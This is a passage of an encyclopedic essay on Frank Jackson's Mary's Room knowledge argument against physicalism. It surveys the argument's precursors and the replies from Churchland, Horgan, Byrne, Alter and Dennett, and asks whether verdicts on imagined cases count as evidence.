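# Frank Jackson's Mary's Room and whether thought experiments count as evidence in philosophy

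## Mary, physicalism and thought experiments

Mary's Room is a thought experiment about colour vision and the mind. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about seeing colours but has never seen colour, and asked whether she would learn anything when she finally did. He answered that she would, and concluded that there is more to the world than the physical. This reasoning, which philosophers call the knowledge argument, is one of the most discussed arguments against physicalism, the view that the world, minds included, is entirely physical. Because Mary does not exist and nobody has run the experiment, the case also raises the question of why a verdict on her should count for or against any theory of what the world contains.

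### The story

Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. In the first version, she studies the world through a black-and-white television monitor; *What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986) adds black-and-white books and televised lectures. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical fact about what happens in people when they look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the effects pass through the nervous system to the vocal cords and the air leaving the lungs when somebody says "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room or gets a colour television, and sees red for the first time. Jackson wrote that it "seems just obvious that she will learn something about the world".

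Some readers question whether anyone could learn all of science in monochrome. Jackson thought so, and remarked that otherwise the Open University, which taught British students by television, would have had to broadcast in colour. The colour of Mary's own skin is a harder problem, but the argument does not depend on solving it. Tim Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, suggests that anyone who finds the room hard to imagine can instead suppose that Mary is blind, learns physics in braille, and then has her sight restored. The example would also work with hearing, smell or taste. It still works if Mary has a stray experience of red in the room, say after taking a hallucinogen. Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, points out that Mary would still be missing something as long as she could not tell whether other people have this experience when they look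 at tomatoes or when they look at grass.

Jackson's 1982 paper introduces Fred before Mary. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and, after a blindfold and a reshuffle, sorts them into the same two groups again. He sees two colours where other people see only red, and they look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his visual system does separate the relevant wavelengths. Jackson argued that however much they learn about Fred's eyes and brain, they will not learn what the extra colour looks like. He then called Fred a rhetorical device and moved on to Mary, because familiar colours make the same point. They arguably make it better, because readers know what Mary is missing but have never seen Fred's extra colour.

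In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Jackson recalled that the psychology department at Monash University in Melbourne had asked him to give a lunchtime talk, on the understanding that he was one of the few people left who rejected physicalism. The talk became the paper's first draft.

### Physicalism, qualia and "what it is like"

Physicalism is the thesis that the world is entirely physical. This is stronger than the claim that the world is largely physical, which hardly anybody doubts, and Jackson stressed the difference because a single non-physical fact would make physicalism false. Physicalists can accept that people have pains, hopes and colour experiences, but they hold that these are physical too, perhaps because they are brain states or whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour. The main alternative is dualism, and Jackson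 held a restrained form of it in 1982. As Gertler notes, his argument supports a dualism of properties, not of substances. It gives reason to believe that experiences have non-physical features as well as physical ones, but no reason to believe in souls.

In her room, Mary has complete physical knowledge, which goes far beyond present science. It covers everything in completed physics, chemistry and neuroscience, and the causal and functional facts that follow from them. The functional role of a state is its place in a pattern of causes and effects. Pain, for instance, typically results from injury and leads to wincing, complaint and avoidance. Mary knows all the physical, causal and functional facts about every state of everyone who sees colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, she even knows the results of psychological experiments on colour, as long as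 they can be stated without words for how colours look.

Jackson admitted in 1982 that he had only sketched what he meant by "physical", and nobody has since produced a definition that all sides accept. The obvious definitions favor one side. If "physical fact" covers every fact about a brain, including how its owner's experiences feel, then Mary knows how red looks by stipulation. If it covers only what a person can state without irreducibly mental words, then anything that can't be stated that way counts as non-physical from the start, which many physicalists dispute. Most writers use the rough understanding given above, which is enough for telling the story, though some objections to the argument depend on how "physical" is defined.

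*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) popularized the phrase "what it is like". Nagel argues that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. This is presumably true of a bat but not of a brick. In ordinary English, people ask what a thing is like when they want a comparison, but Nagel explains in a footnote that he means how an experience is for the one who has it, not what it resembles. What it is like to see red is therefore how red looks to the person seeing it.

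Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities that make up what an experience is like. Jackson's examples include the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches and the experience of tasting a lemon. Philosophers use the word in two ways, and mixing them causes much confusion. Some mean whatever makes an experience feel as it does, and a physicalist can agree that qualia in this sense exist. Jackson, who called himself a "qualia freak", used the word in a stronger sense and held that no amount of physical information includes qualia.

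"Knowing what it is like to see red" can also mean two different things, as the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin showed with a variant of Mary called Marianna, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Marianna leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas, landscapes or view of the sky. She looks at four slides, one red, one blue, one green and one yellow, and wonders which matches what other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue in one sense but not in another, since she might guess that the sky looks to everyone else the way the red slide looks to her. She finds out only when she goes outside. Mary takes both steps at once, because she sees a tomato and knows that it is a tomato. The second step matters more for Jackson's purposes, because it gives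 her knowledge about other people and not just a new experience of her own.

### Earlier versions

Jackson never claimed to have invented the idea, and C. D. Broad had used a similar one in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad asked how much of chemistry one could in principle deduce from the structure of atoms. To set human limits aside, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If all atoms consist of the same particles obeying the same laws, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia dissolves readily in water, and how the gas would affect the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But he could not predict that it would smell at all, let alone what it would smell like, unless somebody told him or he had smelled it himself. Broad inferred that we can learn the laws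 connecting microscopic structure with smells only from experience.

In 1958 the philosopher of science Herbert Feigl replaced the archangel with a Martian who has no compassion or piety and watches human beings commemorate the armistice. Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict everything they would do and say at the ceremony, yet would have no acquaintance with the feelings behind it. Nagel's example was the bat, which finds its way by sonar, detecting the echoes of its own shrieks. Zoologists can study the bat's brain thoroughly, but Nagel saw no reason to suppose that its sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine, and he doubted that we could form more than a schematic idea of what it is like. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic with webbed arms learns only what it would be like for a human being to behave like a bat.

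The thought experiment most similar to Mary's Room appeared in the same year. Howard Robinson's book *Matter and Sense* (1982) opens with a deaf scientist who becomes the world's leading expert on the neurology of hearing. He knows everything about the physical processes, from the eardrum inwards, but does not know what it is like to hear.

Crane shows that these writers drew quite different conclusions from their cases. Broad argued against a form of physicalism that he called mechanism. Feigl defended the view that mental states are brain states, and thought that we know those states in two different ways. Nagel concluded only that we do not at present understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. Even Robinson later explained that he had meant the deaf scientist to pose the physicalist's problem, not to refute physicalism. Jackson, describing his own part in this history,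 told The Philosophers' Magazine that he would take credit for "putting it forcefully and clearly".

Mary became famous, rather than the archangel, because she leaves her room. A physicalist can simply deny that the archangel would be ignorant of the smell of ammonia, and the discussion ends there. But anyone who says that Mary already knew how red looks must explain why she seems to learn it when she leaves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* credits her with breaking the deadlock for this reason, but this credit may be too generous. Her release makes the supposed gap in her knowledge vivid, but it adds no information about what complete physical knowledge contains. A philosopher who believes that the archangel could work out the smell of ammonia will believe that Mary could work out the look of red, and will think her surprise is something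 readers add to the story.

### Imagined cases and evidence

A thought experiment is an imagined case described in order to test or support a claim. The author stipulates part of it and the reader supplies the rest. Jackson stipulates that Mary has complete physical knowledge, so a reader who replies that she would surely have missed a few facts has misunderstood the exercise. Crane observes that her learning something when she leaves the room is a conclusion we are invited to draw, not part of the set-up. A reader can accept the whole story and still reject that conclusion. A case judgement is the verdict a person reaches on an imagined case, by whatever route. Many philosophers would call this an intuition, a word they define in different ways. Here, an intuition is a case judgement, or the impression behind it, that does not rest on conscious inference.

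The standard example of a thought experiment that changed minds comes from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers had held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have good reason to believe it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave a counterexample. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true, and he has good reason for it. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he never counted those.

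Edmund Gettier's three-page paper "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" convinced most epistemologists that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was wrong. Smith, the man in its counterexamples, is fictional, but the definition was meant to hold for every possible knower, so one possible exception refutes it.

The argument from Mary's case to a conclusion about physicalism takes more steps. Physicalism is a thesis about the actual world, where there is no Mary and nobody has complete physical knowledge. Her case bears on it through what she is supposed to have missed about other people. If she knew everything physical about the people outside and still had something to learn about their experience of red, then her physical knowledge left out a fact about them, and the same kind of fact is true of ordinary people now. Jackson made this explicit in 1986. The case is therefore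 a way to test whether the physical facts about people who see red are all the facts about them.

Whether the thought experiment is any good depends on whether our verdict on Mary is evidence. Philosophers sometimes use "evidence" to mean only what can be observed, but a broader sense is more useful here, in which something is evidence for or against a claim if it should raise or lower our confidence in that claim. A confident tone of voice often makes people believe a speaker, but by itself it is poor evidence that the speaker is right. Similarly, a verdict on an imagined case can be firm, immediate and nearly universal, but we still have to ask whether it should change anyone's confidence in the claim.

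In 1982, Jackson wrote that people like him already found it intuitively obvious that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, and that this made a perfectly good argument. Its weakness was "polemical", since many others did not find it obvious, so he looked for premises that would seem obvious to as many people as possible. He also declined to rely on a rival argument, which starts from the claim that there could be exact physical duplicates of us with no consciousness at all, because too many people sincerely denied that claim. Jackson conceded that counting how many people share an intuition might seem a poor way to proceed, but said that with intuitions of that sort there is often nothing better. This is a sensible policy for winning a debate, but it does not explain why a premise that most people find obvious is more likely to be true.

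There are two disputes about Mary, and they are easy to confuse. The first is about what she gains when she leaves the room. Philosophers who agree that she gains something can still disagree about what it is. She may learn a fact that is not physical, come to know an old fact in a new way, acquire an ability, or merely become acquainted with a colour. Others hold that she would learn nothing. Gertler reports that most readers found the thought experiment highly compelling, but that the majority of philosophers reject Jackson's argument against physicalism. Jackson himself gave it up in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism.

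The other dispute is about whether our verdict on Mary is evidence about the world or only about ourselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers give little or no weight to intuitions about hypothetical cases. For them, even a unanimous verdict on Mary would be a fact about human psychology and no threat to physicalism. Settling one dispute does not settle the other. A physicalist who thinks that Mary gains only an ability may still trust judgements about cases in general and regard Gettier's story as decisive. A dualist may think that Mary would learn a non-physical fact, yet doubt that anyone's reaction to the story is a reason to believe that she would.

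## Jackson's argument that Mary learns a non-physical fact

In 1982, Jackson told Mary's story in one paragraph and drew his conclusion in the next. By 1986 a critic had restated the argument in a form he rejected, and Jackson replied with a version in which every step is about other people:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, she does not know everything about them, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
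3. Therefore, the physical account of other people leaves out some truths about them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has handy names for the two premises: the complete-knowledge claim and the learning claim.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. If the conclusion were false, every truth about other people would be physical. Then, by the complete-knowledge claim, Mary would know every truth about them before she leaves, which contradicts the learning claim. A critic therefore has to reject a premise or show that a word such as "knows" or "physical" changes its meaning within the argument.

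Jackson also explained why a gap in Mary's knowledge would be a problem for physicalism. He compared our world with a physically identical one for which complete physical knowledge is complete knowledge. If complete physical knowledge of our world leaves something out, the two worlds must differ. Since they are physically identical, the difference must be non-physical, and physicalism is then false of our world, though true of the other.

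Byrne (2006) points out in *There's Something About Mary* that Mary can't know every physical fact about the actual world, because those facts presumably rule out the existence of a scientist who knows so much. So he limits her knowledge to the much smaller set of physical facts that determine how people see colours, which is all the argument requires.

### What the argument does not depend on

Jackson tried to prevent three misunderstandings. One is that the argument depends on the limits of Mary's imagination. Jackson claimed that Mary would not know what seeing red is like, not that nobody could imagine red without having seen it. If physicalism were true, she would already know and would not need to imagine anything.

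Another possible explanation for Mary's ignorance is that she failed to draw a conclusion from facts she already knew. Someone can know that the committee meets on the first Monday of the month, and that today is the first Monday, and still miss the meeting. Ignorance of this kind would not count against physicalism. Jackson found this explanation very hard to believe. He argued that however much logical skill and patience Mary had, she would not say on seeing red that she could have worked out beforehand what it was like. In the philosopher Laurence BonJour's version, Mary knows the physical facts and whatever relevant consequences follow from them, so carelessness cannot explain her ignorance. But this does not show that the look of red is missing from those consequences, which is a judgement about what follows from a body of facts that nobody has yet collected.

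The argument depends on what Mary learns about other people's experiences, and the remaining misunderstanding is to think it depends on what she learns about her own. When Mary sees a tomato, she has an experience she has never had before and learns facts about it. Physicalists can accept this, because she could not have known those facts before the experience existed, and her brain has since changed. They can't explain what she learns about the people outside in the same way, because those facts were already true throughout the years she spent studying those people.

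### Fred's two reds

Jackson's example of Fred puts the reader in Mary's position. Fred sees two colours in a batch of ripe tomatoes where the rest of us see one. He calls them "red1" and "red2" and has tried without success to teach his friends the difference. Readers can ask themselves whether learning more physiology would help them understand it, without having to pretend they don't know what seeing colour is like. Jackson compared people who doubt that Fred sees another colour to the villagers in H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who never accept that their visitor can see and credit him only with a capacity for avoiding ditches.

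Jackson then imagined that surgeons learn to give other people Fred's kind of colour vision, perhaps by transplanting his optical system after his death. He thought people would be excited to find out at last what Fred had been trying to tell them. But they already had all the physical information about Fred, so if that had been everything, there would have been nothing left to find out. The transplant makes the claim that they would learn something more vivid, but their excitement alone doesn't prove much. Someone who has read everything about parachuting may still be eager to jump, which doesn't show that the books left out a fact.

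Jackson also uses Fred to distinguish his argument from Nagel's argument about the bat. No amount of information about Fred, physical or not, would give us the knowledge he expresses by saying that he himself is seeing the colour, because we are not Fred. Jackson thought that physicalists and their opponents should agree about that. His complaint was that we don't know a property of Fred's experience, which we would know after the operation without having become Fred. He also didn't think the difficulty of imagining a bat's experience from our own threatened physicalism. We can work out how an unfamiliar shade of blue would look from the shades we have seen, and we can't do the same for sonar, but physicalism doesn't imply anything about how far human imagination can extend.

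The philosopher Sam Coleman has since used Fred against the knowledge argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Coleman distinguishes two senses of "objective". A property is objective in the weaker sense if any creature with the right sensory abilities and enough intelligence could understand it, and in the stronger sense if a creature could understand it without having any particular experience. Fred's extra red seems to be objective only in the weaker sense, since anyone with eyes like his could know it but nobody could learn it from a book. Coleman argues that physical properties need to be objective only in the weaker sense. If he is right, a fact can be physical even though no lecture could have taught it to Mary.

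### Churchland's objections

Jackson wrote his 1986 paper in response to the physicalist Paul Churchland, who had published three objections the year before. Jackson answered each of them.

In Churchland's version of the argument, Mary knows everything about brain states but not everything about sensations, so sensations are not brain states. This relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that if two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Churchland objected that "knows about" changes meaning between the two premises. Mary knows about brain states by having mastered the sentences in neuroscience textbooks. Knowing about a sensation of red seems to be more like having a certain representation in the brain, or being able to tell red from other colours. So she might know the same thing in one way but not in the other.

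Jackson agreed that the argument was bad as Churchland stated it, but denied that it was his. He never granted that Mary knows everything about brain states, because in his view she does not know about the qualia that go with them. She has complete *physical* knowledge, and the question is whether that is all the knowledge there is. This is a good answer to Churchland's version, but Jackson acknowledged that there is a better form of the objection, on which Mary may gain a kind of knowledge that is not knowledge of any truth. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains only an ability. If they are right, the claim that she learns something does not show that she was missing a fact.

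Churchland next objected that the argument proves too much. If the mind were made of non-physical stuff, "ectoplasm", and Mary learned everything about its hidden workings from black-and-white lectures, she would still not know what it is like to see red. If her ignorance refutes physicalism in the original story, it should refute dualism in this one.

Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could teach Mary some truths about qualia but not all of them. She could learn that qualia do not appear in the physicalist's account, or that the quale we associate with yellow differs from the one we associate with blue nearly as much as white does from black. But to turn the argument against dualism, one has to suppose that the lectures taught her everything that is true according to dualism, including how red looks, which is implausible. They could plausibly teach her everything that is true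 according to physicalism, because studying physics does not require a colour television.

The reply saves Jackson's kind of dualism, which holds that there are non-physical properties. It also shows how much the argument depends on the assumption that lectures can convey everything physical. Lewis, whom Byrne quotes, remarked that our starting point was "that lessons couldn't help", not just that *physics* lessons couldn't tell Mary what it is like. If no lessons on any subject could tell her this, the problem may be with lessons rather than physics. Torin Alter, now one of the argument's leading defenders, made a similar point in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the argument needed the premise that all physical facts can be learned from lectures, and that nobody had established it.

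Finally, Churchland argued that if Mary had a completed neuroscience, she might well be able to imagine seeing red. He compared her to trained musicians, who can imagine the sound of a chord they have never heard from the names of its notes, and then recognize it when somebody plays it. Jackson replied that his claim was about what Mary would know, not what she could imagine. This reply seems too quick. If she could work out from her neuroscience how red looks, and could tell that she had got it right, she would know what it is like to see red without leaving the room. Churchland's musicians are not guessing how the chord sounds, and Jackson's distinction between imagining and knowing helps him only if Mary would be guessing how red looks.

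### Physical terms and physical facts

The word "physical" is a bigger problem for Jackson's argument than the word "knows". In *Jackson on physical information and qualia* (1984), Terence Horgan distinguishes two things Jackson might have meant by "physical information". Information might be physical because it is expressed in terms that belong to, or follow from, an adequate physical theory. Or it might be physical because it concerns only physical things and properties, whatever words we use. Suppose the felt quality of seeing red is a property of the brain. Then "seeing red feels like this" gives physical information in the second sense, even though it contains no word from neuroscience, because the feeling it describes is physical.

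If Mary knows everything that can be put in physical terms and still learns something, she gains knowledge that she did not have in physical terms. A physicalist can accept this, because new knowledge may not be knowledge of a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but believes that he is in Venice and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam, yet he learns something when he realises "I am in Amsterdam". Many philosophers would say that he has learned no new fact about where anybody is, but has come to know an old fact in a new way.

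To refute physicalism, Jackson needs Mary to know every physical *fact* and then to learn a further fact. The encyclopedia's entry makes clear that he intended this argument. But he must infer that Mary knows every physical fact because she knows everything in physical terms, and that she learns a new fact because she gains new knowledge. Most physicalists reject the second inference, and a few have attacked the first. The philosopher Owen Flanagan distinguished the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything, and argued that Mary's case threatens only the claim about language. His difficulty is explaining what makes a fact physical if physical language can't express it. Alex Moran suggested in 2023 that a fact is physical in a broad sense if it holds wholly because of the facts of fundamental physics, but critics question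 whether facts that depend on physical facts in this way must themselves be physical.

Jackson replied to Horgan in a footnote. He meant that if physicalism is true, anyone who knows everything expressible in physical language knows everything. He did not mean that knowledge must be in physical language to count as knowledge. As it stands, the claim he intended is just what Horgan denied, and Jackson gave an argument for it in 1995.

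The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument begins with water. You can't deduce that water covers most of the planet from "H2O covers most of the planet" alone, even though water is H2O. The deduction works once you add that H2O is the stuff that fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear and has little or no taste. It failed at first because the description of H2O was incomplete. Jackson concluded that if physicalism is true, a full enough physical description should allow us to deduce the psychological facts as well. Philosophers call this a priori entailment, which means that ideal reasoning could derive one truth from others without further observation.

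Byrne uses this idea to state what is probably the best form of the argument. While she is in the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour experience. If physicalism is true, all the other facts about colour experience follow from these a priori, so she is in a position to know them too. But on her release she learns a fact that she was not in a position to know. Therefore physicalism is false. In this form, the argument no longer implies that every truth outside the vocabulary of physics counts against physicalism. Physicalists can accept that trees grow on some mountains, although this is not a sentence of fundamental physics, as long as the physical facts settle that it is true.

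Byrne finds a gap even in this version, because a person can't deduce something she is unable to think. He imagines a monkey who is superb at logic and knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. There are also exactly seventeen plane symmetry groups, which classify the symmetries of repeating flat patterns. The monkey can't work out that the two numbers are equal, because he has no idea what a symmetry group is. His failure doesn't show that the equality is anything more than arithmetic and group theory. Perhaps Mary similarly lacks a concept that people get only by seeing red. Then she wouldn't know how red looks even if that did follow from the physical facts.

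One remedy is to let Mary experience red while she is still in the room. Daniel Stoljar calls her "Experienced Mary". She can now form the thought that other people have *this* experience when they look at tomatoes, yet it still seems that she cannot deduce from the physical facts whether they do. She could scan her brain during the experience, discover that other people's brains are in the same state when they look at tomatoes, and confidently guess that they have it too. But then she would be relying on an observation of her own case, not just deducing the answer from the physical facts. So the story can avoid the monkey's problem, but only by changing what the argument relies on.

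### How good are the premises?

The change matters because Jackson introduced Mary in 1982 to persuade people who, unlike his fellow "qualia freaks", did not already find it obvious that physical information leaves something out. Physicalists would reject that claim on sight, but they might separately grant the two claims in her story: that a person could learn all of physical science in black and white, and that she would learn something on first seeing red.

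The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 survey of the general public by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in which 82% of respondents answered that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. The result held across a range of demographic groups. It is good evidence that most people agree with Jackson on this point. It is much weaker evidence that there is a fact Mary doesn't know, because someone who thinks she lacks only an ability or an acquaintance with red could give the same answer.

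Jackson declined to rely on a rival argument, which he called the modal argument and which is now better known as the zombie or conceivability argument. As he presents it, the argument starts from scepticism about other minds. Someone who doubts that other people have feelings may be unreasonable but is not making a mistake in logic, because no amount of physical information about a person logically entails that the person feels anything. On this argument, physical duplicates of us with no consciousness are therefore possible, and whatever we have that they lack can't be physical.

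Jackson accepted that the zombie argument was aimed at the right target. But he called its central intuition, that zombies are possible, "disputable because it is disputed", and pointed out that even Robert Kirk, who had once shared it, had come to doubt it. Jackson said that a defender of the knowledge argument might come to believe that zombies are possible, but only because the Mary case had already given them a reason to.

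Byrne argues that the Experienced Mary case doesn't separate the knowledge argument from the conceivability argument. When we judge that she could not work out how tomatoes look to other people, we are judging that this does not follow a priori from the physical facts. But one standard form of the conceivability argument starts from the same premise. Byrne allows that the new story may help people see that the premise is true, but says it adds nothing else. Jackson originally wanted a premise that people would accept whatever they thought about zombies, but anyone who doubts that zombies are possible also has reason to doubt the premise of the repaired argument.

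By 1986, Jackson was calling his premises "highly plausible, though admittedly not demonstrable", a weaker claim than that they seemed obvious. He admitted that he had no proof that Mary gains factual knowledge about other people as well as abilities, but he thought that this was about as good an objection to a theory as one could expect in this part of philosophy. Most philosophical arguments are in the same position. But if the premises are only plausible, they have to be weighed against the case for physicalism, and someone with strong independent reasons to believe physicalism may reasonably reject a premise instead.

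### Structure and felt quality

The argument still has defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Howard Robinson, Martine Nida-Rümelin, David Chalmers, Brie Gertler and Torin Alter. Alter defends it at book length in *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023), where he tries to say, without knowing what future science will discover, what Mary's lectures could and could not contain.

The claim that Mary knows the whole physical truth faces a problem known as Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. Present physics is incomplete and probably wrong in places, so it can't be what we mean by the whole physical truth. But if we mean the physics of the distant future, it may use concepts that nobody can now imagine, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether Mary could learn it from a black-and-white screen.

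One answer is that future physics will at least be the same kind of knowledge as present physics. It will describe structure, meaning how things are arranged, how they change and which laws relate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alter's definition of structural information as whatever we can fully express in the vocabulary of logic, mathematics and laws of nature, perhaps with the addition of space and time. If all physical knowledge is structural, the claim that Mary has complete physical knowledge looks much easier to defend, because black-and-white materials can fully convey equations, diagrams and causal laws, however strange they turn out to be.

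The other half of the argument is that structure does not yield felt quality. As Jackson notes in his reply to Churchland, Mary can learn from a lecture that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white does from black. She could also learn the position of every colour relative to every other, and the brain processes that correspond to each position. These facts about structure tell her how the colours are related, but they seem to leave open what yellow looks like. More facts of the same sort would describe the relations in greater detail, but on this view they would not tell her what the colours themselves look like.

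The structural version improves on asking readers what Mary would say when she saw a tomato, because it offers a reason why completed science would not help her. A physicalist will ask why a felt quality could not just be a sufficiently rich structure, and the defender may have to rely on cases like Mary's to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tom McClelland put the problem as a dilemma in 2019. If defenders have no independent reason to think that completed science would leave out felt qualities, we should not accept the knowledge argument. If they do have such a reason, it refutes physicalism by itself, and they don't need Mary. In the structural version, she seems to serve more as an illustration than as a premise.

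Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle what to believe instead of physicalism. One option is the property dualism Jackson defended in 1982. He held that the non-physical properties of experience have no physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism, which he later found he could not defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dualist can also hold that mind and body affect each other, but this conflicts with the popular view that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

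Alter argues that the knowledge argument refutes all the standard versions of physicalism, but the conclusion he prefers is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. On this view, physics describes what things do and not what they are in themselves. We learn from physics that an electron repels other electrons and attracts protons, but not what gives it these dispositions. Russellian monists hold that intrinsic properties underlie the ones physics describes, and that these intrinsic properties make up consciousness. On their account, Mary's lectures left these properties out because the lectures covered only structure. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism*, count Grover Maxwell, Michael Lockwood and Chalmers among the view's supporters.

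Russellian monism is attractive because it seems to put consciousness inside the physical world, where the causes are, instead of alongside it. Critics reply that if physics describes only dispositions, then the dispositions, not the intrinsic properties, do all the causing, which would leave consciousness with no effects, as in epiphenomenalism. Alter and Coleman defend the view against this charge in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*.

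Whether the view counts as physicalism is partly a matter of terminology. Stoljar suggests that the hidden properties are themselves physical. In that case, the claim that Mary knew every physical fact is false, and physicalism survives. Byrne observes that this is the most concessive reply to Jackson, since those who give it accept that his argument reveals something spectacular about what the world is made of. He also worries that the hidden properties seem no less mental than physical.

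Cutter raises a more damaging objection in *Against the Middle Ground*. He argues that anyone who accepts arguments of this type against physicalism should reject Russellian monism on similar grounds and become a dualist. He works mainly with the conceivability argument but says that his reasoning also applies to Jackson's. Suppose Mary learned the intrinsic nature of every particle in a stranger's brain, as well as the brain's complete structure. If it seems that she still couldn't deduce how red looks to the stranger, the reasoning that led from physicalism to Russellian monism should lead on to dualism. If a Russellian monist answers that we can't tell whether she could, because we have no idea what those intrinsic natures are, a physicalist can say the same about completed neuroscience.

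## The view that Mary would learn nothing

Many physicalists who reject Jackson's argument still agree that Mary would learn something when she first saw a tomato. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. He thought that somebody with complete physical knowledge would know how red looks before seeing it, and that this sounds absurd only because such a person is so hard to imagine.

In 1991 Daniel Dennett gave the story a new ending. Mary's captors decide to let her see colours and, as a trick, make the first coloured thing she sees a bright blue banana. She immediately complains that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. When they ask how she knew, she reminds them that she knows everything about the physical causes and effects of colour vision. She had already written down exactly what a yellow or blue object would do to her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would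 give her. She was not surprised by how blue looked.

Dennett, in *Sweet Dreams* (2005), admitted that many readers, perhaps most, had not understood his blue banana story. He meant that Mary had worked out beforehand what it would be like for her to see blue and yellow, not just that she would find some way of telling them apart on the day. He didn't claim to have proved this. He called his ending and Jackson's "two little fantasies pulling in opposite directions", and thought that neither had any authority without an argument.

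### Knowing a lot and knowing everything

Dennett called Mary's story an "intuition pump", meaning a scenario that draws a strong reaction without much of an argument. He thought it worked by getting readers to imagine the wrong thing. Complete physical knowledge is too vast to picture, so they picture a brilliant scientist who knows a great deal, perhaps everything in today's textbooks. Dennett agreed that such a scientist would learn something on leaving the room. In 1991 he compared the mistake to imagining that Mary is filthy rich and drawing conclusions about what would follow if she owned everything.

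The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real scientist a little like Mary, Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and was completely colour-blind. By Dennett's reasoning, Nordby's case can't settle whether Mary would learn anything, because he knew only what vision science had discovered by then.

Dennett may be right that many readers imagine Mary knowing less than the story says, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers doubt that the intuition comes from any such error. His diagnosis also leaves open whether more knowledge of the same kind would tell her what seeing red is like. Underestimating a billionaire's fortune could explain why someone doubts that she could buy a certain island, but not why they doubt that she could buy the number seven.

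Dennett responds by asking for proof that Mary could not deduce how red looks. He imagines a sceptic asking how she did it, and replies that she deduced how red would look in a proof of 4,765 steps. Green took her another 300, and the other colours were easy after that. When the sceptic objects that there are no such proofs, Dennett asks which established fact or principle rules them out, and the sceptic can only say that it is obvious.

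Commenting on a draft, the philosopher William Lycan argued that we can put what we know about a sensation of blue into words only by comparing it with something else. We end up saying "It's like ... *this*", and nobody can deduce a "this" from impersonal scientific information. Dennett replied that this was a large theoretical claim that needed its own defence. He said that a few words can tell somebody who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, and a good novelist can convey Paris by moonlight in a few thousand. Red might take a few billion, but Mary could read them all. He compared the look of a colour to the torn edge of a Jell-O box. There is nothing mysterious about the edge, even though it is too intricate to describe and the only practical way to detect its shape is to see whether the other half of the box fits.

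This reply works only if the look of red is complicated enough for a long description to capture. Red does not seem to have parts in the way that a triangle has sides and corners. Paul Churchland argued in *The Direct Introspection of Brain States* (Churchland, 1985), the paper Jackson answered in 1986, that this appearance may be misleading. Untrained listeners hear a chord as one sound and only later learn to hear the notes in it. He cited Edwin Land's retinex theory of colour vision, which specifies every colour humans can see by three values, one for each of the wavelengths to which the cones in the retina respond. He suggested that colour sensations may be three-element chords in the brain.

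If so, Mary would at least have something to calculate. But her task would be harder than the musician's, since a musician who works out an unfamiliar chord has heard the separate notes before. Mary has seen only white, black and grey, in which the three values are roughly equal, so she would have to work out what an unequal mixture is like without having experienced one.

### Recognising red

Churchland also described a test. Suppose Mary has learned to think about her own sensations in the terms of completed neuroscience, so that where other people notice a sensation of grey, she notices a certain rate of firing in a certain layer of her visual cortex. We then give her a stimulus that puts her brain into the state we call a sensation of red, which in Churchland's made-up example is a frequency of 90 hertz in the "gamma network". He thought she might well identify it by introspection alone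 as the state that a tomato would cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. L. Hardin similarly claimed in 1992 that Mary would recognise the colours when she first saw them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cruder method, in which she uses a brain scanner to see that her brain is doing what other people's brains do when they see blue.

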